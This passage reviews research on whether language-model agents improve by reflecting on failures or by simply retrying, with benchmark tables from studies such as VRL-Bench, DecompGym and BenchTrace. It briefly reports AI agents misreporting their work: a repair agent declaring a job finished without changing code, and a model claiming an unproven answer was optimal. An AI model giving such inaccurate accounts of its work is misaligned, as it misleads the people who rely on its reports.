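Reasoning models do seem able to correct some of their own mistakes. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that follow an obvious contradiction from those in which a model flags a step as doubtful before any obvious contradiction appears. Ordinary models made almost none of the second kind. Small reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, made them consistently. The count includes only cases that ended in a correct answer, so it doesn't show how often flagging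 a step led to a wrong one.

Errors that survive this process are still hard for the model to find. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B had to judge flawed solutions to puzzles. It succeeded in 44.1% of cases when another model had written the solution and in 17.3% when it had written the solution itself. *RiddleBench* attributes the gap to the model's bias in favour of its own work. Selection may explain part of the difference, since QwQ had already checked its own solutions while writing them, so the remaining errors were ones it had missed.

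### What has changed since 2023

The nearest thing to a repeat of Huang and colleagues' experiment with recent models comes from Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. They had five models answer, review and revise without any outside feedback. SAT problems ask for a set of true and false values that satisfies every clause of a logical formula. BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning puzzles, and HLE, or Humanity's Last Exam, tests expert knowledge. The scores show accuracy before and after the review for four of the models:

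| Model | SAT | BBEH, open questions | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (2.5 Pro on HLE) | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

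Most scores rose, so the finding that reviewing an answer usually makes reasoning worse no longer holds for models in general. The gains were largest on SAT, where a model can check its answer one clause at a time, though a few lines of code could do the same check perfectly. No model changed more than 2.1% of its SAT answers from right to wrong. Among the BBEH puzzles, the review also helped more when the answers were easier to verify.

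A higher score doesn't always mean that the model recognised its mistakes. DeepSeek V3.1 first answered 13.5% of HLE questions correctly, then abandoned its correct answers to 8.5% of the questions during the review. Its score rose only because the other 86.5% of its first answers were wrong, which left far more room for lucky changes than for unlucky ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro abandoned more than a quarter of its right answers on the same test and gained about one point. But on the open BBEH questions, Gemini 3 Pro abandoned only about one in 200 of its right answers and fixed about one in eleven of its wrong ones, which is real evidence of judgement, although its score rose by just 1.4 points.

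Some of the old failures persist. In Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and scored slightly worse as a result. Huang and colleagues' objection about the number of calls also applies to Stav and colleagues' results, which compare the review with a single answer but not with several separate answers.

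The broad claim that language models can't correct their reasoning without outside feedback no longer holds after SCoRe and the reasoning models. It still holds for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with simple review prompts, and comparisons still need fair first prompts and equal numbers of calls. For a strong reasoning model, an extra round of review after the answer now seems more likely to waste calls than to make the answer worse, unless the task has something definite to check.

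## Does reflecting on a failure beat simply trying again?

A Reflexion agent has an advantage over a model that reviews its own answer, because it is told that its last trial failed. It also gets another trial, which alone can raise its success rate. Language models generate text partly at random, so an agent that starts again with the same prompt may take different actions. If each trial succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k trials is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. An agent that succeeds in 30% of trials would therefore have a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three trials, without learning anything.

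The right control is therefore the same agent trying again without any text from its earlier failures, as in the baseline for Reflexion's household tasks.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, shows how much the choice of control matters. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model, wrote short Python programs for the 378 tasks in MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. The harness ran the tests after each attempt and allowed up to eight retries. Verma varied only what the harness added to the prompt for a retry. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, and the sizes are in billions of parameters:

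| What the retry prompt added | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry, first attempt only | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Nothing | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| The failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| The failed program and its test results | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the failure first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Retrying with test results seems to raise the smallest model's score by 12.2 points over a single attempt, but that score is 6.1 points lower than when the model retries with no memory of its first attempt. Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33 to 68% of retries, against 2 to 14% when they started afresh. The loss from anchoring was largest where first attempts were poor. It was 13.8 points for a DeepSeek-Coder model that got 20.1% of its first programs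 right, and 1.9 points for the largest Qwen model. That trend suggests that the much stronger models of late 2026 would lose little from anchoring, though it doesn't show that they would gain from feedback.

### VRL-Bench: six trials with and without memory

*VRL-Bench* applies this control to agents that act, using WebShop and MiniWoB, a collection of small web-page tasks such as logging in or booking a flight. The agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 nano or GLM-4.7-FlashX, all without extended reasoning. Each agent had up to six trials per task and stopped at its first success. All methods shared the same first trial, so luck in that trial favoured none of them.

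WebShop repeats the same request after each reset, so a note about a particular product can stay useful. MiniWoB presents a new instance of the same kind of task, perhaps with a different username, so a note has to be about the method to stay useful.

Besides Reflexion, the comparison includes two newer ways of keeping lessons. Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites a running sheet of advice, and ACE adds entries to a playbook. Their developers designed both to collect lessons across many tasks, but here they could use only failures on the current one. VEX², the benchmark developers' own method, plans how to use the remaining trials. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within six trials:

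| Environment and model | Memory-free retry | Reflexion | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE | VEX² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 85.8 | 89.4 | 93.9 |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 81.6 | 84.5 | 87.0 |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 84.1 |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45 | 51 | 46 | 59 | 61 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39 | 55 | 45 | 50 | 56 |
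| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50 | 46 | 39 | 45 | 58 |

Retrying alone raised the number of WebShop requests GLM-4.7-FlashX completed from 33 to 50 out of 100. Reflexion beat retry in four of the six settings, but only its 16-point gain with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop (95% interval 8 to 25) is clearly larger than chance would explain. Its two losses, of 1.3 and 4 points with GLM-4.7-FlashX, could also be due to chance. The clearest evidence that memory can do harm is Dynamic Cheatsheet's 11-point loss with GLM-4.7-FlashX on WebShop (interval 3 to 19).

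These intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for variation between repeated runs of the same agents. The benchmark also makes 18 comparisons between older memory methods and retry without correcting for their number, so one or two could appear significant by chance. Still, the large WebShop gain differs from the original Reflexion experiment, where the notes added almost nothing on WebShop. The newer model may write more useful notes about a failed purchase than GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 could.

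### Equal trials are not equal costs

*VRL-Bench* gives every method the same number of trials, but an agent that uses reflections reads and writes more text in each trial. With GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, Reflexion used about 78,500 tokens per request, while retry used about 21,700.

Retry succeeded on 11 of the 72 requests that had failed on the first trial, or about 3% of the remaining failures per try. At that rate, it would need about 14 retries to match Reflexion's 27, using roughly 48,000 tokens per request. It could need even more, because the rate would probably fall as the easier requests dropped out. Even so, Reflexion's 16-point advantage might well shrink or disappear if both agents could use the same number of tokens.

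*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared reflection with a vote among separate answers on mathematics problems, using the same number of tokens for each. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below the vote. The ordinary version of Reflexion has the model judge whether it needs to retry, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model never reflected because it judged all its answers correct. These models were not told whether they had failed, which makes the test harder than WebShop, but the results show how easily gains from a method's extra tokens can be mistaken for a benefit of its design.

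### What happens when the agent sees its notes less often?

The developers of *VRL-Bench* also repeated Reflexion's ALFWorld and HotPotQA experiments with GPT-4o-mini. They varied how often the agent saw the reflections it had written. In some runs it saw them before every retry, in others never, and in the rest the harness hid them at random in 25, 50 or 75% of retries. The table shows the cumulative percentage of tasks solved in the two extreme cases:

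| Trials so far | ALFWorld, notes always shown | ALFWorld, no notes | HotPotQA, notes always shown | HotPotQA, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 68.7 | 64.2 | 43 | 42 |
| 3 | 76.1 | 67.2 | 46 | 44 |
| 4 | 76.1 | 70.9 | 48 | 47 |
| 5 | 76.1 | 71.6 | 49 | 50 |
| 6 | 76.1 | 74.6 | – | – |

On ALFWorld, the agent with notes was 12 tasks ahead of the agent without them after three trials. It then solved no more tasks, while the agent without notes kept solving them and finished only two behind. On HotPotQA, the notes made almost no difference at any point.

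The best ALFWorld result, 81.3%, came from hiding the notes in a quarter of the retries. Averaged over all six trials, this schedule was 7.1 points better than having no notes (interval 0.9 to 13.3), but its final score is not reliably better than always or never showing them. This fits the familiar trade-off between exploitation and exploration. An agent that always follows its notes uses what past trials seem to show, but gives up trying alternatives in case the lesson is wrong or incomplete.

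The notes did make the agent less repetitive. Without them, an estimated 37.6% of ALFWorld retries repeated the exact actions of an earlier failure, compared with 10.9% when the agent saw its notes. On HotPotQA the figures were 20.0% and 4.9%. This drop in repetition differs from Verma's result, probably because a Reflexion note describes a failure in a few sentences, while Verma's prompts contained a whole program that the model could copy. None of the 461 exact repeats succeeded, but most of the changed attempts failed too. Only 19.5% of them succeeded on ALFWorld and 6.0% on HotPotQA.

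Agents with and without notes also solved different tasks. On ALFWorld, the agent with notes solved 15 tasks that the agent without notes failed, and failed 13 that the other solved. But two runs of plain retry would also differ, so these counts alone can't show that the notes caused the difference.

### Why did retries rescue no questions in the Reflexion experiment?

GPT-4o-mini answered 36 of 100 HotPotQA questions correctly on its first trial and 50 after four retries without memory, so retrying corrected 14 of 64 failures. Shinn and colleagues reported that retrying corrected none in their experiment, which made the whole improvement look like it was due to reflection. In a smaller comparison in their appendix, reflection added 12 correct answers per 100 questions for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, fewer than the 14 GPT-4o-mini gained just by retrying.

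One possible explanation is that the retries were too similar. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature zero, Verma's models returned exactly the same program every time, which would make a retry useless. Shinn and colleagues report a temperature of 0.7, so this would explain the zero result only if that setting didn't take effect in the baseline runs. Some repetition can still occur at higher temperatures, though, since GPT-4o-mini repeated itself in about a fifth of its HotPotQA retries without notes.

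The choice of model alone may explain the difference. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 100 HotPotQA questions, also with feedback from the known answers. A ReAct agent answered 32% correctly in one attempt, 38% in the best of 50 and 42% in the best of 250. If 49 extra attempts solve only about six more questions, it is not surprising for a handful of retries to solve none.

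In the same test, Reflexion reached 51%, compared with 38% from 50 attempts without reflections. This is good evidence that the reflections helped GPT-3.5 on HotPotQA, perhaps mainly by moving it away from an answer it would otherwise have kept giving. GPT-4o-mini found new answers more easily by itself, so it had less to gain. On WebShop, GPT-3.5 completed 35% of requests with reflections and 32% without them, with 30 attempts in each case, and the reflections were often too generic to be useful.

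### VEX²: planning the remaining trials

VEX² is designed to keep the benefit of a lesson without committing every remaining trial to it. After each failure, a language model receives the actions and results of all failed trials so far and the number of trials left. It lists alternative approaches, divides the remaining trials among them and adds guidance for the next trial. The agent receives all of this before it starts again.

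In one WebShop task, the agent bought a kosher sea salt that did not fully match the request. With Reflexion, it bought the same product again in all five remaining trials. VEX² instead assigned three of those trials to trying a different product, one to checking the first product's options, and one to a new search. The agent then tried three products and succeeded on its fourth trial. The developers picked this example to illustrate the contrast, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

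VEX² solved more tasks than simply retrying in all six settings, by 1.6 to 6.6 points on MiniWoB and by 8 to 17 on WebShop. The gains are clearly larger than chance for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 nano, but not for GLM-4.7-FlashX. VEX² beat Reflexion by only one point in Reflexion's best setting, but by 12 points where Reflexion did worse than retrying, so it seems to protect an agent from bad lessons more than it improves on good ones.

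The agent can ignore the plan, since the harness does not enforce the division of trials. The developers also did not test the parts of the method separately, so the improvement could come from listing alternatives, knowing how many trials remain, or just reading a fuller record of the failures. VEX² used 1.6 to 4.1 times as many tokens as retry, although on WebShop it used fewer than Reflexion.

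### 181 failed software repairs

A programming agent's failure leaves more evidence behind than a shopping agent's. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini try to repair 75 real faults in Python projects, six times each. Of the 449 usable attempts, 181 failed. They then had the agent retry each failed attempt from the original code in five ways: with nothing added, with a shortened transcript of the failed attempt, with a lesson the model had written from that transcript, with an automatic digest of the test results, and with both the lesson and the digest.

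| What the retry prompt added | Failures repaired | Difference from plain retry, with 95% interval | Difference if a repair must not break other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8% | – | – |
| Transcript | 39.2% | +9.4 (−0.5 to +18.9) | +5.0 |
| Lesson | 37.2% | +7.2 (−2.3 to +17.4) | +7.2 |
| Digest of test results | 35.4% | +5.5 (−1.2 to +12.8) | +2.2 |
| Lesson and digest | 39.8% | +9.9 (+1.5 to +19.1) | +2.8 |

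Every kind of memory did better than a plain retry, but none of the gains is statistically significant after Ye and colleagues correct for making four comparisons. The results are consistent with either a useful benefit or none. A smaller sample could have been misleading. After 46 of the 75 tasks, the transcript appeared to gain 18.6 points, which would have been significant, but it lost 5.9 points on the other 29.

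The written lesson did no better than the transcript it summarised. It was 1.7 points behind, with an interval from 8.7 points worse to 4.9 better, and it needed an extra call to the model. Repeating the experiment on 85 failures of the larger GPT-5.4 gave a similar result, with the lesson 3.5 points behind and an even wider interval. This directly challenges Reflexion's central idea, that a failure becomes more useful when the model puts it into words. However, fewer of the repairs based on the lesson broke other tests (3 of 67, against 11 of 71 with the transcript). Ye and colleagues suggest that agents that had seen the failed test output may have aimed their repairs too narrowly at those tests, but they ran this check only after seeing the main results.

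Memory seems to have helped mostly by keeping the agent working. A plain retry ended without any change to the code in 30.9% of cases, often because the agent declared the job finished. With the transcript, this fell to 13.8%. When the agent edited the code, it nearly always found a file that needed changing, with or without memory.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the agent only needed to know that it had failed, by starting some retries with a notice of the failure and nothing more. Across 156 of its failures, GPT-5.4-mini repaired 28% after a plain retry, 31% with the notice, 37% with the lesson and 43% with the transcript. The gap between the transcript and the notice was the only significant result among twelve comparisons. This is some evidence that the details of the failure matter, even if a summary of them adds nothing.

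### Some failures are much harder than others

If each try independently had a 30% chance of success, five retries would repair 83% of the failures (1 − 0.7⁵). At the slightly higher rates that the agent reached with memory, they would repair 90%. The agent actually repaired only 118 of the 181 failures (65%) in at least one of the five ways. It repaired 17 failures in all five ways, compared with about one expected from independent retries at the with-memory rates.

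As with GPT-4's Blocksworld plans, the likely reason is that some failures are harder to repair than others. Ye and colleagues found an intraclass correlation of 0.40 between retries of the same failure. This measure is 0 if their outcomes are no more alike than those of retries of different failures, and 1 if they always agree. Suppose the chance of success varies between failures according to a beta distribution, a standard way to describe an unknown probability, with this correlation and the observed average success rate of 36%. About 60 failures would then be expected to remain unrepaired after five tries, and about 19 to be repaired every time. The actual numbers were 63 and 17.

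This has two consequences for comparing reflection with retry. The first few retries fix the easier failures and so rescue far more tasks than later ones, which means a lesson has to work on the harder failures to make a lasting difference. The variation also makes small benefits hard to detect. Ye and colleagues estimate that a study would need 106 to 210 tasks with failures to find a 7-point effect reliably, and theirs had 52. Effects of that size are similarly hard to detect in *VRL-Bench*, which has 100 WebShop requests per model.

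### When the feedback names the fault

The best recent result for reflection comes from *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026). *DecompGym* tested 12 models on writing programs for large optimisation problems using a prescribed method, which divides the problem into a master problem and smaller subproblems that exchange information. The models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the test is close to the state of the art in late 2026. A program had to run within a minute, give a feasible answer within 1% of the best one and use the prescribed method, which a separate GPT-6 Astra judge checked by reading the code.

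The models solved 853 of 972 tasks at the first attempt. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all of theirs, so they had no failures to reflect on. For the 119 failures, Cheng and colleagues compared fresh attempts with reflective retries, in which the model diagnosed the failure before revising its program. One reflective retry solved 94 of the failures, while one fresh attempt solved 67. After up to nine retries, reflection had solved 117 and fresh attempts 110, so the lead shrank from 27 tasks to seven.

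Claude Sonnet 5 accounts for much of the early lead. In one task, it had to write a program that planned how to cut long pieces of stock into the lengths ordered with as little waste as possible. Its first program found an answer that used 87 pieces, the true minimum, and reported it as optimal. The judge rejected this because the program had compared only the cutting patterns it had generated, which did not prove that no better answer existed. After reading the judge's explanation, the model added the missing proof and passed. Without the explanation, it made the same unproven claim in all ten attempts.

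When a model makes the same mistake every time, trying again can't fix it, and outside feedback supplies information that more random tries would not. If Cheng and colleagues had accepted unproven claims of this kind, the early lead would have been eight tasks instead of 27.

The quality of the feedback made a large difference. The next reflective attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases after the judge had named a fault in the method, but in 25 of 64 when the model knew only that its answer was not good enough. These results do not isolate the effect of the written diagnosis, because the reflective retry also included the old program and the judge's explanation, which the fresh attempt lacked. A retry with the explanation but no diagnosis would show how much the reflection itself contributed.

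### More discoveries, in fewer places

*MADE* (2026), a benchmark for scientific discovery, gives an agent a measurement for every proposal instead of a single verdict at the end. The agent proposes new materials and learns the formation energy of each, which indicates whether the material would be stable. It can't test every material it might propose.

In *Does Verbal Self-Reflection Transfer to Long-Horizon Scientific Discovery?*, Tan, Tsang and Qian gave a ReAct agent eight search episodes in each of 30 chemical systems and carried its reflections from one episode to the next. Reflection added 4.6 new stable materials per episode with Qwen3-30B-Instruct and 6.5 with Qwen3.5-122B. The yield also rose from episode to episode, which they take as a sign that the agent was learning and not just getting lucky.

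However, the reflections led the agent to explore fewer combinations of elements and concentrate on families of materials close to the threshold of stability. That was a good strategy where promising families were easy to find. Where stable materials are rare and scattered, an agent could settle on a mediocre family and miss a better one, but Tan and colleagues did not test such cases directly. They also found that the agent sometimes failed to follow its own reflections.

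### When is a reflection worth more than a fresh try?

A simple model shows when a lesson should help. Let q be the chance that a fresh try succeeds and c the chance that the agent's diagnosis is correct. A retry succeeds with probability s if the diagnosis is correct and w if it is wrong. Reflection improves the next trial if

cs + (1 − c)w > q.

Suppose a diagnosis is right half the time, a correct one gives an 80% chance of success, a wrong one always leads to failure, and a fresh try succeeds 20% of the time. Reflection then doubles the success rate on the next trial, from 20% to 40%. But if the agent keeps the same diagnosis, it can never solve more than half the tasks. After three retries, the reflecting agent has solved 50% of tasks and the agent that simply retries has solved 49%. After five, the simple retries lead by 67% to 50%. In ALFWorld, retrying similarly erased most of reflection's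 early lead. A real agent may escape this limit because it can write a new diagnosis after each failure, although the agent that kept buying the same salt did not.

Reflection is therefore most useful when only one or two trials remain, perhaps because each is slow or expensive. When many quick, inexpensive trials remain, the agent should run some of them without its notes. But if the model always makes the same mistake, as with Claude Sonnet 5's unproven claims, q is close to zero and a correct diagnosis beats simply retrying, however many retries the agent has.

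Informative feedback helps because it makes the agent more likely to diagnose its failure correctly. When a judge has read the code and explains the fault, the agent has little left to guess. An agent told only that its purchase was rejected has to work out whether the product, size, colour or price was wrong, so the value of reflecting depends on how often it identifies the cause correctly.

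## Are the lessons agents write correct, and do they carry over to new tasks?

Reflection helps only if the agent notices that something went wrong, finds where in the trajectory it happened, explains why, and acts differently when a similar situation comes up. Most tests of reflection report only a success rate, which doesn't show which of these four steps failed. A low score can therefore mean that the agent wrote a wrong lesson or that it ignored a correct one.

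Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *BenchTrace*, measured the steps separately. They collected 1,821 episodes, each a record of one trial, from six tasks: text adventure games, ALFWorld, a grid world, simple science experiments, shopping for sets of products, and planning trips for a group. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the main failures in each episode, and a person resolved their disagreements. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 then read the episodes and answered three questions:

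| Question | Measure | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent's performance have room for improvement? | Correct answers | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| In which steps did it go wrong? | Overlap with the marked steps, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| What went wrong in these steps? (The prompt named the right steps.) | Score from a model acting as judge, from 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The overlap is the number of steps in both ranges divided by the number in either. For both models, fewer than 30% of reflections passed all three questions in a row with an overlap of at least 0.6.

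The 94% overstates how well the models detect failures. The prompt included the agent's final score and the maximum possible score, and every episode contained at least one marked failure, so a model that always answered yes would probably have done better. On trip planning, where the mistakes were subtler, accuracy was only 60% for Qwen3-32B and 66% for GPT-4.1.

In the cases Huang and colleagues used to link reflections with later behaviour, more reflections failed at locating the mistake than at explaining it, although the researchers call explanation the main bottleneck. These cases were operation failures, which are mistakes in a single step, such as repeating a command that the game has just refused. The model noticed the failure in 3,302 cases, also located it in 745 of them, and also explained it correctly in 363.

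### Does a correct reflection change what the agent does?

To test the fourth step, the harness shows an agent an episode with a certain kind of mistake and lets it update its memory. It then places the agent in a recorded episode, just before the same kind of mistake happened, and lets it continue from there. The failure avoidance rate is the share of these cases in which the agent doesn't make the mistake. An agent without memory also avoids some mistakes, because it acts differently from the agent in the recording, so the difference between the rates with and without memory measures its effect.

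These are the rates in per cent for Qwen3-32B. The last column gives the best of six methods that learn from past episodes:

| Task | ReAct, no memory | Reflexion | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text adventures | 30.1 | 31.9 | 43.1 |
| ALFWorld | 15.4 | 16.1 | 28.5 |
| Grid world | 24.0 | 24.5 | 40.5 |
| Science experiments | 51.2 | 57.9 | 64.5 |
| Shopping | 57.8 | 53.7 | 61.2 |
| Trip planning | 33.6 | 35.9 | 39.5 |

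Reflexion made little difference on most tasks. With GPT-4.1, which was tested only on the text adventures and ALFWorld, it did slightly worse on both than using no memory. In five of the six tasks, a method that stores past episodes and retrieves the relevant ones did best. Small differences in this table mean little, because the rule used to decide whether an agent repeated a mistake is imperfect. A person and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked 180 cases and agreed on 132, and the rule matched their verdict in 82% of those 132.

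Correct reflections were associated with better behaviour. For operation failures, agents avoided the mistake in 48.5% of cases when the model had correctly noticed, located and explained the earlier one, and in 37.3% of the other cases. When the model had located the mistake but explained it wrongly, the published figures imply a rate of about 21%, compared with 40% when it had not located the mistake. A wrong explanation of the right step may do more harm than a note about something else, but the cases come from tasks that differed greatly in how often agents avoided the mistake, which could account for part of the gap. The reflections measured were also the model's answers to the three questions, not the notes the agents stored, which may have been better or worse.

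### Gomoku: more legal moves, but no better choices

An agent may not have learned the skill in question even when a memory changes its behaviour and raises its score. *Artifact-to-Capability* (Ban, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gomoku, a board game won by the first player to get five stones in a row. The agent used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and received the 15 × 15 board only as a list of coordinates. Its three opponents were fixed programs, the strongest of which searched two moves ahead, so the experiment didn't test play against opponents that adapt.

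After each game, a Reflexion agent wrote one lesson. Ban and colleagues built six memories, one for each combination of opponent and feedback, with seven lessons in each. The feedback was either the result alone or the result with all the moves. They then froze the memories and had the agent choose one move in each of 1,756 positions. A separate program had identified the good moves, such as those that completed five in a row or blocked the opponent from doing so.

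With the memories, the share of good moves rose from 8.0% to between 9.2% and 10.3%. An illegal move, such as one to an occupied point, never counts as good. If "pass" means choosing a good move, then

P(pass) = P(legal) × P(pass given legal).

The table applies this identity to the empty memory and to the memories with the smallest and largest gains:

| Memory | P(legal) | P(pass given legal) | P(pass) |
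|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 49.8% | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Smallest gain | 63.8% | 14.5% | 9.2% |
| Largest gain | 83.5% | 12.3% | 10.3% |

With each of the six memories, more moves were legal, but a smaller share of the legal moves were good. If that share had stayed at 16.0%, the memory with the largest gain would have reached 13.4% good moves overall.

With its lessons, the agent might have started to move legally in harder positions, which would lower the average without any loss of skill. Ban and colleagues checked this for two of the memories by counting only positions in which the agent moved legally both with and without its lessons. In those positions, it found a good move 12 fewer times with one memory than without lessons, and 19 fewer times with the other. Making fewer illegal moves is still a benefit, but a few lines of code that reject occupied points would achieve it more simply.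 Some lessons may also have been irrelevant, because the memories came from games against particular opponents and the test positions came from other games.

Lessons that work separately can also fail when combined. In the same study, one agent was based on Voyager, a method that stores experience as small programs. It had one program for building attacks and a script that chose the final move. The script checked for threats to block before checking for a winning move. In all 20 games against the strongest opponent, the agent could have won immediately but instead blocked one of the opponent's two winning points and lost on the next move. Without the attacking program, it won all 20 games.

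### False lessons that stay in memory

A wrong lesson can affect every later trial if the agent keeps reading it. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied published logs of a Reflexion agent that used GPT-3.5-turbo in ALFWorld. The agent needed at least one reflection in 50 of the 134 rooms. In 16 of those 50, at least half of the reflections after the first were nearly identical to an earlier one. None of the 121 reflections from these 16 rooms named the task's object. One task was to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. All 14 reflections on it were about a tomato and a microwave, although the harness restated the correct task at every reset.

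Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation. It differs from an ordinary hallucination because the agent stores the false statement and acts on it again. The tomato may have come from a worked example in the prompt, as the faulty advice in the mug-and-lamp note probably did.

It is less clear how much harm the false notes did. When Dixit and colleagues erased the agent's memory before every trial, it solved two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt. These had taken seven and eight trials with its notes. It failed to solve the other 14 within ten trials, and they conclude that those tasks were too hard for the model. They also state that the original agent, which kept its notes, solved none within ten trials, but their own list shows that it needed fewer than ten for 12 of the 16 tasks. If the list is right, the agent solved most of these tasks despite its false notes, and did worse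 without notes.

Code that extracts the facts of a failure can prevent the crudest errors in an agent's notes. Dixit and colleagues used a short program to list the actions that the agent had repeated or that had produced "Nothing happens", and added this list and the task to the reflection prompt. The right object then appeared in 86% of notes, and the agent solved three of the 16 tasks. GPT-4o-mini named the right object in every note without this help, but solved only two. Forgetting the task may therefore be a problem only for weak models, and fixing it is not enough to make an agent succeed.

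### Lessons tied to one situation

A Reflexion agent writes notes to use when it retries the same task. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian et al., 2026) distinguishes three kinds of memory: stored trajectories, reflections on single trajectories, and general rules drawn from many trajectories. Rules are the most ambitious kind because they are meant to help with tasks the agent has not seen.

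In the text adventures, Huang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B learn from a mistake in one game and then play another. The agent scored 23.9 without memory and lower with all six learning methods, between 17.6 and 23.0. AutoSkill scored lowest but was the best at avoiding the repeated mistake, which it did in 46.2% of cases, compared with 26.7% without memory.

Two notes about a detective game suggest a reason. One was to always go north from the police chief's office and never enter the restaurant before checking the mayor's home, which is useless in a game without those places. The other, more general note was to examine objects that characters hand over, read any documents, and avoid areas where the agent had died before. A specific note is more useful if the agent returns to the same game, so the best level of detail depends on the next task.

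Huang and colleagues also report that agents forget early lessons. After nine unrelated episodes, the failure avoidance rate of EvoTest, which revises both its memory and its prompt, fell from 48.1% to 16.7%. Reflexion's fell from 26.7% to 16.7%, while ReMem, which selects and reorganises what it has stored, stayed at about 36%. But the rate also fell for ReAct, which had no memory, from 23.3% to 8.3%, so the later test cases were probably harder. Judging by the percentages, there were also probably only about a dozen cases after nine episodes.

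### ReasoningBank: a bank of lessons for new tasks

*ReasoningBank* is one of the better-tested attempts to make lessons reusable. In this method, by Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, the agent works through a sequence of different tasks, with one attempt at each:

1. The harness compares the new task with earlier ones, using lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and puts the lessons from the most similar tasks into the prompt.
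2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A language model reads the trajectory and judges whether the attempt succeeded, without access to the correct answer.
4. The model writes several lessons. A success yields strategies to repeat, and a failure yields mistakes to avoid. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description, and the advice itself.
5. The harness adds the lessons to the bank and leaves the existing ones unchanged.

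A typical lesson covers how to find information about a particular user on a website. An early version was an instruction to look for navigation links. Later versions added instructions to recheck identifiers and use the site's search and filters to make sure the agent had found everything.

The main test was WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. The bank raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Extra attempts are unlikely to explain these gains. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash without memory scored 39.0% with one attempt and 42.2% when it chose the best of five. With the bank, it scored 49.7% with one attempt.

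Most of this benefit came from lessons drawn from successful attempts. With those alone, the shopping score was 46.5%, so lessons from failures added only about three of the eleven points. Many WebArena tasks also use the same few websites, so advice about one task can easily help with the next. Transfer to unfamiliar kinds of website was much weaker. On the Mind2Web benchmark, which tests this, the share of steps Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly rose from 31.9% to 36.6%, but the share of tasks it completed without any error rose only from 1.0% to 1.6%.

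In *Meta-Policy Reflexion*, Wu and Qu (2025) instead turned reflections into short rules. An agent using Qwen3-32B collected rules over five rounds on 60 ALFWorld tasks, then attempted 74 new tasks once each and solved 87.8%. Reflexion needed six rounds on the new tasks to reach 86.9%. Adding a check that blocked invalid actions raised the score to 91.4%. The comparison doesn't include an agent with neither rules nor reflections on the new tasks, so it doesn't show how much the rules contributed. ALFWorld also has only a few types of chore, so a rule from one task can easily fit another.

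### Why can memories get worse when a model rewrites them?

A bank of lessons grows with every task, so many methods have a model condense it periodically. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe a case where this made an agent less accurate. The agent, which worked with everyday apps, had an accuracy of 66.7% with a memory of 18,282 tokens. At the next update, the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory.

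ACE has the model propose small, separate entries, which ordinary code merges into the existing playbook. Each entry has counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. The ACE paper reports an average gain of 10.6% over other methods on agent tasks.

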